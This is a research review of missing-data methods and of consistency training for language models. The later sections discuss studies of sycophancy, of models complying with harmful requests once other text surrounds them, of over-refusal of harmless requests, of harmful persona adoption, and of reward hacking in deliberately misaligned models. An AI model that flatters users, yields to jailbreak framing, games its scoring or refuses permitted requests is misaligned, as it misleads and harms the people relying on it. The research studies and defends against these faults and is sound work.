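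The practical evidence is weaker. Bertsimas and colleagues found that on simulated data, filling gaps with the most common category lowered accuracy, measured by R² or AUC, by 0.07 to 0.13 compared with giving missing values their own category. On real outcomes, the choice made no clear difference (p = 0.29). They also compared filling gaps with the mean to using MICE, which repeatedly predicts each feature from the others. On simulated data, MICE improved accuracy by 0.004 for linear outcomes and 0.032 for nonlinear ones when values were missing completely at random, but reduced it by 0.10 and 0.13, respectively, when extreme values were missing. On real outcomes, the two methods did not clearly differ on average.

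### Missingness indicators in practice

A missingness indicator makes every gap recognisable without restricting the choice of imputer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that better imputation improved predictions only slightly under MCAR, and even less when they repeated their experiments with larger values more likely to be missing. In these later experiments, better imputation without an indicator made XGBoost and SAINT slightly less accurate on average. They attribute this mainly to the good performance of mean imputation, which leaves the gaps recognisable.

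XGBoost can also handle missing values without an imputer. With half the values missing completely at random and no indicator, this worked better than any of the four imputers. Adding the indicator allowed XGBoost to benefit from missForest, the most elaborate of the four. Still, no combination was consistently best. XGBoost with missForest and an indicator beat all the others on only four of the 19 datasets.

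*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) is about predicting bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters. A missingness indicator gave better discrimination and calibration than median imputation, carrying the last value forward, MICE, mixed models or a version of missForest. The study also warns that the reasons for missing data can differ between hospitals and change over time. If one hospital tests only very ill patients and another tests everyone, a missing result means something different at each, and a model that ignores missingness may then transfer better. This seems to me the best case for invariance to missingness, though it applies to which results are missing, not to what those results would have been.

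### Imputers trained on the prediction task

If realistic imputed values matter so little, training an imputer directly on prediction errors might work better. In Bertsimas and colleagues' 2021 experiments, training imputation and prediction together improved accuracy by 6 per cent when data were strongly MNAR, but made little difference under MAR.

Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested a similar idea when the pattern of missing values changes after training. Their method starts from an ordinary imputer's estimate and learns a correction that reduces the classification loss, while penalizing large corrections. The table compares it with the best of five ordinary imputers on each of up to 36 datasets. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points.

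| Training → use | Average difference | Share of cases won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 30% missing | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% → 50% missing | +12.4 | 74% |
| 30% → 10% missing | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% → 70% missing | +10.6 | 82% |
| MCAR → MAR | −1.3 | 24% |
| MCAR → MNAR | +17.8 | 80% |
| MNAR → MAR | −2.7 | 23% |
| MNAR → MCAR | +13.5 | 80% |

Task-aware imputation helped greatly in some mismatches and hurt slightly in others. Without a mismatch, it retained 89.3 per cent of the accuracy on complete data, barely more than the 89.0 per cent retained with column means. Extra masking during training is the simplest way to prepare a classifier for a higher missing rate, but the classifiers used with ordinary imputers apparently trained without it, so part of the advantage may come from a weak comparison.

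The study also confirms that an imputer's reconstruction error is a poor predictor of its classification performance. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.16 to 0.32, depending on the version of the method.

### Averaging over what a test might show

Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, is more critical of indicators and instead recommends imputing a record many times, making a prediction from each completed version and averaging the predictions. This accounts for uncertainty about the missing value without giving the model a special rule for missing data.

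Mertens compared the methods in simulations with three predictors, two of which could be missing. One alternative, fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing values, quickly runs out of data. In one setting, a data set of 1,000 records had, on average, fewer than one record with both values missing.

The scoring puts missingness indicators at a disadvantage, however. Mertens measures how close each prediction comes to the true risk given the complete record. In half the scenarios, missingness also depends on the outcome, so an indicator helps to predict it. A model that uses this information gives predictions further from that true risk, even if it predicts the outcomes better.

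Averaging can also take a lot of computation. Mertens used 1,000 imputations per prediction. In *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning*, Gögl, Xing and Yau (2026) train a network to output the average directly. Its prediction from partial data should equal the average of the predictions it would make once the rest is known. In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value.

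Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 0.30 before a blood test. With probability 0.2 the result will raise the estimate to 0.90, and otherwise it will lower it to 0.15. The expected estimate after the test is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

so the model obeys the rule, however much the result changes its estimate. If the expected value were 0.45, the model would already have reason to think its estimate of 0.30 too low. Correct probabilities always obey the rule. A trained network need not, because it learns its responses to partial and complete records from a finite sample.

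The martingale penalty is the squared difference between the current prediction and the expected later one, which here is zero. A squared-distance penalty instead compares the current prediction with each possible later one:

0.2 × (0.30 − 0.90)² + 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.15)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09

The same comparison works for representations. Let z be the representation of the partial record and Z that of the record after the missing values arrive. Z is random as long as those values are unknown. Let m be its average given the partial record. Then z − Z = (z − m) + (m − Z), and squaring and averaging gives

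E‖z − Z‖² = ‖z − m‖² + E‖Z − m‖²

The cross term disappears because m − Z averages to zero. The first term on the right is the martingale penalty. The second is the variance of the later representation, which measures how much the new information changes it. A network can reduce the squared distance by moving z towards m, which is useful, or by responding less to the new information, which is often harmful. In the sepsis example, only the second option is left, and the squared distance reaches zero only if the blood test no longer affects the estimate.

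This objection applies mainly to squared-distance penalties where training adjusts the representations of both views, as in CRIB's penalty for time series. If the representation of the complete record is a fixed target, training cannot reduce the variance term, so the best z is m, as the martingale rule requires. The student that Ravula and colleagues trained to match a frozen teacher had such a target, apart from the scaling to length 1.

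### Two imputations and what they depend on

To compute the martingale penalty, one needs the average m over all possible completions. Using a single completion would give the ordinary squared distance, including the unwanted variance. Gögl and colleagues therefore impute each partial record twice, independently, and use

(z − z_a) · (z − z_b)

where z_a and z_b are the representations of the two completed records. Because the draws are independent, the expected product is the product of the expectations, ‖z − m‖².

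In the sepsis example, both imputed results are bad with probability 0.04, and the product is then (−0.60)² = 0.36. Both are good with probability 0.64, and the product is 0.15² = 0.0225. They differ with probability 0.32, and the product is −0.60 × 0.15 = −0.09. The average is 0.0144 + 0.0144 − 0.0288 = 0, as it should be. Unlike a squared distance, a single product can be negative, but the products are correct on average.

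The estimate's accuracy depends on the imputer, whose two draws should reflect the full range of plausible missing values. Gögl and colleagues train the imputer by squared error on the hidden values, which favours conditional means. They then add random noise to its input to obtain two different completions. The imputation loss does not make the spread of these completions match the real uncertainty.

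If the two completions were identical, the product would be the ordinary squared distance between the partial view and its imputed version. If both stayed close to the conditional mean, the network would learn the prediction for an average patient instead of the average prediction across completions. These differ when the network is nonlinear, as Le Morvan and colleagues showed for conditional-mean imputation. On a simulated table, the two-draw estimate was closer to an average over 128 draws than the single-draw estimate was, so the completions did vary. For the learned imputer, though, the 128 draws came from the same imputer, so the test did not measure whether its average was right.

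The penalty also needs a prediction or reconstruction loss beside it to prevent collapse, since a constant output satisfies the rule perfectly.

Even with a prediction loss, a heavy penalty can make a model ignore late information. Gögl and colleagues analyse a linear model that learns from complete records and leaves out missing features when it predicts. With the numbers from the two-feature example, a penalty weight of 1 cuts the coefficient of x2 from 1 to 0.36. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.44 when x2 is missing but rises from 0 to 0.15 when it is present. As the weight grows, the model stops using x2. A missingness indicator would avoid this conflict, because the best predictions for complete and partial records satisfy the rule exactly.

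### Accuracy with partial data

Gögl and colleagues tested the method on time series, tabular data and images with 5 to 80 per cent of the information available. The table shows classification accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of availability, for networks trained with labels. "Imputation only" adds the loss that trains the imputer but no martingale penalty. For time series and tabular data, they tested four versions of the penalty, applied to either predictions or representations, with or without a slowly updated teacher.

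| Data | Base network | Imputation only | Martingale versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated series, end missing | 32.0 | 33.3 | 37.5–41.9 |
| Simulated series, scattered gaps | 26.6 | 26.7 | 29.4–31.5 |
| Activity sensors | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.3–88.8 |
| Traffic | 85.9 | 85.1 | 82.4–90.5 |
| Share prices | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.0–58.2 |
| Handwriting | 15.3 | 15.6 | 26.8–39.1 |
| Spoken digits | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.4–40.1 |
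| Simulated table | 32.8 | 36.8 | 42.3–44.0 |
| Census | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.0–81.0 |
| Bank marketing | 81.4 | 82.3 | 89.1–89.5 |
| Credit risk | 70.1 | 69.0 | 69.2–72.4 |
| Phonemes | 73.5 | 74.6 | 74.9–75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.1 | 35.3 | 38.3 |
| STL-10 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

The gains on handwriting and spoken digits are large, but the paper's headline gains use the best version for each dataset, which favours the method. On the traffic data, three of the four versions did worse than the base network. Still, one fixed version, with the penalty on predictions and a slowly updated prediction layer as teacher, averaged 54.9 per cent over the seven time series, compared with 47.8 for imputation alone, so choosing the best version doesn't explain the whole improvement. Imputation alone did as well as the best martingale version on share prices and better on STL-10.

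The gains were smaller when the main training stage used no labels. The best version raised accuracy from 35.6 to 40.8 per cent on the simulated series with missing ends and from 55.5 to 62.5 per cent on the traffic data. On the real tables, it added between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

Gögl and colleagues also added the method to SimCLR and BYOL. Over five tables, it raised BYOL's average accuracy from 60.1 to 70.9 per cent, but imputation alone reached 69.9. It raised SimCLR's average from 67.9 to 70.6 per cent, and imputation alone reached 70.2. On phonemes, both did better with imputation alone than with the martingale penalty added. The penalty helped SimCLR more on images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 21.3 per cent for plain SimCLR, about 26.9 with imputation and 32.4 with the penalty as well.

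One test used cancer data from 17 patient groups, in which some patients already lacked some data types. The partial view hid some of the types a patient did have, and the task was to rank patients by survival. The four martingale versions beat the original network in 8 to 13 groups, and imputation alone beat it in six. The version that did better in 13 groups raised the average share of correctly ordered pairs only from 0.641 to 0.645.

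### Calibration and a possible loss on complete data

The calibration results look more impressive. On the simulated series with missing ends, the penalty on representations reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from about 0.26 to 0.04. A base network trained only to classify complete series remains confident when most of the evidence is missing.

Some of this improvement may have come at the expense of accuracy on complete data. On the same simulated series, the base network's accuracy was on average 39 percentage points lower with partial data than with complete data, while the penalised network's was only 2 points lower. With partial data, the base network's average accuracy was 32.0 per cent and the penalised network's was 41.4 per cent. If these figures come from the same predictions, the base network classified about 71 per cent of complete series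 correctly and the penalised network about 43 per cent.

The labels in this simulation depend on the last five of 16 time steps. A network that mostly ignored those steps would lose little when they went missing, as the linear analysis predicts for a heavy penalty. The tuning procedure could not have prevented this, because Gögl and colleagues chose the penalty weights by accuracy with 5 to 80 per cent of the information available, without considering accuracy on complete inputs.

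### The missing invariance baseline

None of the accuracy comparisons includes the same network with a plain squared-distance penalty. Gögl and colleagues trained such a network on the simulated table, but only to compare the two ways of estimating the penalty, and they do not report its accuracy. SimCLR and BYOL encourage agreement between views, but their training differs in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the martingale rule. The experiments therefore show that coupling partial and complete views often helps, but not that the martingale rule works better than invariance.

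The comparison also lacks a network trained to predict labels from masked records. The base network's label loss uses only complete records, so it is poorly prepared for a test with as little as 5 per cent of the information. As in the earlier experiments on tables and cancer records, masked training with labels might have brought most of the benefit on its own. The researchers also reused the imputation weight they had tuned for the martingale networks in the imputation-only condition, which gives the penalty a further advantage.

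*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison using labeled text. Its models classify a text as it arrives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The standard method trains the model to predict the final label from every beginning of the text, which is equivalent to masked training with labels. The paper's alternative uses the label only for the complete text. For each shorter beginning, the target is a reference model's prediction after one more token.

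This method enforces the martingale rule without an imputer, because real texts supply the next token. The reference model stays fixed while the current model trains, so training cannot reduce the loss by making later predictions less responsive. A tunable version mixes the later predictions with the final label.

On four text classification benchmarks, the method improved accuracy for both partial and complete texts. With one family of language models, it helped about as much as using a base model ten times as large. These results are stronger evidence for the rule than the experiments with Gögl and colleagues' method, because the competing model here also learned from incomplete inputs.

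Maystre and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified process that passes through several stages, each with W possible states. Each state is equally likely to lead to any state in the next stage. The usual method estimates the outcome for a starting state only from sequences that began there. The consistency method also learns from sequences that began elsewhere and later passed through the same states. With enough data, its squared error is W times smaller. The example favours this method because the starting state has no influence on the outcome and because, unlike these states, long text beginnings rarely recur exactly. Maystre and colleagues accept that the theory does not strictly apply to language models. But it identifies a condition under which later predictions are better targets than labels, namely that many different partial records lead to similar fuller ones.

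## Language models trained to keep the same activations under altered prompts

An imputed record contains less information than the original, so the best prediction often has to change. Adding irrelevant text to a language model's prompt removes no information about the question, so invariance is the right target. For example, if a user asks which of two answers is right and mentions a preference for answer A, the prompt still contains the full question, and the model should answer as if the user had expressed no preference.

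Language models often fail to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. Many tend to agree with whatever the user believes, a fault called sycophancy. Some refuse a harmful request on its own but comply when other text surrounds it. Consistency training is meant to correct both faults by making the model treat the altered prompt like the clean one. Researchers can apply it to the model's responses or its activations, and have tested both approaches on the same models.

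### Matching responses or activations

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the response-level method, BCT. The model first answers the clean prompt, then is fine-tuned to give the same response to the altered prompt, using the ordinary loss for predicting text. This resembles masked training with labels, except that the model supplies its own labels. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo with one kind of misleading cue reduced biased reasoning by 86 per cent on new tasks, and by an average of 37 per cent for other kinds of cue.

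Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the idea to hidden activations and called the result activation consistency training (ACT). A transformer keeps a vector for every token of the prompt, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. ACT minimises

average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(altered prompt) − h⁰_{t,l}(clean prompt)‖²

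where h_{t,l} is the residual stream at token t after layer l, and h⁰ is its value in the model before training. The clean side is therefore a fixed target, like the output of a frozen teacher. ACT uses only the prompts, so the model never trains on a particular response.

### Why ACT compares only the final tokens

Suppose the clean prompt is a sum with two possible answers, and the altered prompt is the same text with "I like answer A" in front. The sum's tokens appear in both prompts, but their activations differ because they can depend on everything before each token, including the user's opinion. ACT compares the activations of these shared tokens at the end of the two prompts and skips the opinion.

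When Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at all positions, the model's behaviour diverged. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the words of the opinion have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Training then forces the model to represent them as padding or as unrelated words, which could damage its ability to process ordinary text. Matching only the shared ending was more stable. But if the added text comes last, the prompts may share little more than the end-of-prompt marker.

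Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean prompt and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the altered prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. When they patched every layer at every position in the prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without patching. When they patched only layer 20, it did so 65 per cent of the time.

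Patching simulates a model that has reduced the activation distance to zero over the whole prompt. The same model reached 64 per cent after ACT, improving about 40 per cent as much as it did with full patching. ACT's narrower comparison may explain some of the shortfall, since full patching also overwrote the activations for the user's opinion.

### Resistance to the user's opinion

For the main sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with and without a wrong suggestion. The table shows the percentage of suggested answers each model avoided and the percentage of unaltered questions it answered correctly.

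| Model | Avoided suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | Correct answers: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

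On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT did about equally well. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model in the study, ACT gained 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT gained 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2.

The choice of target responses strongly affected the results. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of Gemini's own, its accuracy on unaltered questions fell to 66.4 per cent. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards its clean response and away from its response to the altered prompt. This was the best method on Gemma 2 2B, at 72.0 per cent, but it made Gemini more sycophantic.

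### Harmful requests and over-refusal

For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They measured how often each model complied with altered harmful requests and how often it answered harmless requests that looked harmful. A fall in the second figure means the model refuses too much. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over two tests.

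| Model | Harmful, complied: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless, answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 | 19 | 9 | 83 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 | 19 | 10 | 84 | 85 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 58 | 27 | 94 | 95 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 | 48 | 15 | 95 | 97 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 38 | 6 | 94 | 88 | 76 |

BCT reduced harmful compliance more than ACT did in every model, and the difference was largest in the newer ones. Its main drawback was over-refusal in Gemini, whose rate of answering harmless requests fell by 18 percentage points. ACT had little effect on over-refusal in the Gemma models. The two harmless sets contain only 191 prompts in total, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

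The researchers had expected ACT either to fail or to work much better than BCT, because it constrains the model's computation more directly, but it did neither. Further measurements on Gemma 3 4B showed that the two methods change the model in different ways. During BCT training, the activations for clean and altered prompts moved further apart even as the responses became more alike. ACT brought the activations closer together but hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can therefore learn to ignore a cue without representing the two prompts alike. Using both losses on Gemini gave almost the same results as BCT alone, although the small weight on ACT may have left it with little influence.

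### Penalties on other parts of the network

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each part. The MLP penalty is the cosine distance between hidden states inside the MLP on the two prompts. Training leaves the MLP's weights fixed, so it can only change what attention passes to the MLP. The attention penalty measures how differently each token distributes its attention over earlier tokens in the two prompts.

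The effect of the MLP penalty depended heavily on the distance measure. In Gemma 3 4B, the user's suggestion raised the probability of the suggested answer by 0.53 before training. After training, the increase was 0.07 with cosine distance, 0.16 with squared distance and 0.36 with squared distance between normalised vectors. Gautam and colleagues suggest that normalising destroys useful differences in magnitude. This can't explain the poor result, because cosine distance ignores magnitude too, and for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. The cause is perhaps the much smaller scale of the loss.

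They then compared all four methods on five models. The second column below shows how much of the cue's original influence remained on new questions of the kind used in training. The third column gives results from a separate sycophancy test, where 50 per cent would mean no sycophancy.

| Method | Influence remaining | Sycophancy on the separate test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 78% |
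| ACT | 4% | 80% |
| MLP penalty | 19% | 84% |
| Attention penalty | 2% | 84% |

The activation-level methods almost eliminated the trained cue's influence but changed results on the separate test much less. As with image classifiers, a small penalty on the training perturbations does not guarantee stability under other perturbations.

BCT's poor result in the second column conflicts with the earlier study. On Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found BCT as effective as ACT, but here it reduced the cue's influence only from 0.436 to 0.418. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues describe one shared recipe for their sycophancy runs, so BCT may have needed stronger training.

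The results on harmful requests are also mixed. On one test, the attention penalty halved compliance in the two Gemma 3 models but raised it from 6 to 27 per cent in Qwen3-4B. The paper's summary lists results for ACT on these tests, but they are identical to BCT's, and according to the detailed results, ACT was not tested.

### Where activation-level methods failed

In one of the newer tests, the misleading text comes after the whole prompt. Each token's activations in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without the added text. A penalty on the distance between them is therefore zero from the start and provides no training signal. BCT compares predictions after the added text, which the text can affect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition increased compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before training, 50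 after ACT and 0 after BCT. The MLP penalty also worked, but only when combined with BCT.

Gemma 3 27B's replies read as increasingly distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In a second test, Gautam and colleagues continued the rejections for 20 turns and measured the share of final replies that another model rated as highly distressed.

| Training | Everyday requests | Mathematical puzzles |
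|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instruction data | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention penalty | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLP penalty | 88.8% | 94.7% |

All three activation-level methods made the model worse on everyday requests but made little difference on the puzzles. Ordinary fine-tuning also increased distress on everyday requests, so part of the harm there may not be specific to matching activations.

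Gautam and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The clean prompt is the original question, so most of the conversation has no clean counterpart to match. Their penalties also treat every part of the activations equally, though only a few directions may control the distressed tone. The first reason is more convincing, because the second would also apply to sycophancy, where the same penalties worked. BCT avoids the problem by training directly on calm replies, some of which another model rewrote to fit the conversation.

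In a third test, the prompt began with biographical facts about a famous person, which can lead a model to answer as that person. Some of these people were harmful, and others, such as scientists, were benign. Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on one harmful person and tested it on 44 people. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values.

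| Method | Took on harmful identity | Score, harmful people | Score, benign people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| Attention penalty | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| MLP penalty | 0% | 100 | 60 |

The MLP penalty suppressed the harmful identities completely but also lowered the score for benign people from 90 to 60. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer engage constructively with biographical information. But the model scored exactly 60 for every benign person and 100 for every harmful one. A model that ignored the biographies would score about the same in both cases, so the paper's explanation seems incomplete.

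In a plain-language summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend activation-level training when every compared token has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops during a response. The failures with late text and repeated rejection support this rule. The first recommendation is less certain because BCT performed strongly in Irpan and colleagues' experiments.

The paper also reports that BCT against distress can make a model comply with more harmful requests, raising the compliance rate from 49 to 87 per cent. But its appendix gives the same two figures as refusal rates, which would make the change an improvement. Until this contradiction is resolved, the result is not evidence of a side effect.

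### Helpful cues lose their influence too

Some users know the subject, so a model that ignored all suggestions would lose useful evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training teaches a model to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, the attention penalty and a method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) that matches the rates of sampled answers.

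Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the training objective, which uses the same clean target whether the suggestion is right or wrong. If a suggestion is real evidence, a model trained this way learns to discount useful information, as does a model trained to ignore a blood test.

Training usually had a large effect when the suggestion came before the answer options, as in the training data, and a much smaller one when it came after them. Rate matching on Llama was the least sensitive to position. A test that uses only wrong suggestions in the trained position would miss both problems.

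### Training models that already misbehave

Consistency training also assumes that the model responds well to the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what happens when this assumption is false. They created 108 misaligned models by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

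Some models learned reward hacking, exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Others learned sycophancy from about 20 arithmetic examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, and then tended to confirm wrong answers too. A third group was trained on risky financial advice and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. The last group learned a spurious correlation, treating any mention of ambience in a restaurant review as a sign of a positive rating.

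Five of the seven methods train the model on its own selected or revised answers, and the other two are BCT and ACT. One of the five, for example, samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 per cent. Sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent of runs and increased in most of the others. Spurious correlations showed no clear trend.

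ACT and BCT had larger effects than most of the other methods. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, and the number of runs out of 20 in which the rate fell.

| Fault | ACT | Runs improved | BCT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
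| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

ACT reduced reward hacking most reliably but also increased sycophancy the most on average. BCT's increase in sycophancy was less consistent and could be due to chance.

The large reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. Average MMLU accuracy was 28 per cent after ACT and 26 per cent after BCT, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with about 52 per cent after the other five methods. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat. However, the MMLU results contradict each other, because the same 482 runs of the other five methods average about 52 per cent when grouped by method but only 25 to 42 per cent when grouped by model. Without reliable capability scores, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real.

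### How the faults persist

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and samples, and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms, from repeating questions to guessing the tests. As evidence, they compared training answers from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it concerns differences between models rather than one model's stability under altered prompts.

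Africa and Mani also tested whether choosing among several answers causes the changes. In theory, choosing the highest-scoring answer increases or reduces misbehaviour depending on whether better-scoring answers tend to be more or less misaligned. The scores were mostly unrelated to misalignment, and using a single answer often worked as well as choosing among 16. They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the kind of text the model trains on.

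As a control, they trained models on the models' own single most likely answers, without selecting or revising them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, while sycophancy hardly changed. They infer that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy, although the difference from this control was statistically significant for only one of the five methods. None of these experiments explains the results for ACT, which does not train on generated answers.

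For ACT and BCT, Africa and Mani offer a simpler explanation of why their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts, and training passed this behaviour on to the altered prompts.

This explanation does not fully fit the prompts they describe. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, while the altered prompt proposes a wrong answer and asks whether it is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. The prompts also have different final sentences, so ACT has almost no shared ending to compare. The rise in sycophancy may partly come from matching unrelated tokens, which resembles the all-position training that Irpan and colleagues abandoned.

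A perfectly consistent model treats the altered prompt exactly as it treats the clean one, so it repeats any mistakes. If it gets a sum wrong on the clean prompt, consistency training teaches it to keep the wrong answer when a user suggests the right one. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments on harmful requests by discarding examples where the model complied with the clean request. Such a filter works only for faults that someone can recognise in the clean responses.

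The danger also depends on the model's earlier training and size. With the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the same methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it usually fell in smaller models. Africa and Mani did not test ACT or BCT at that size. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards, especially when its size changes.
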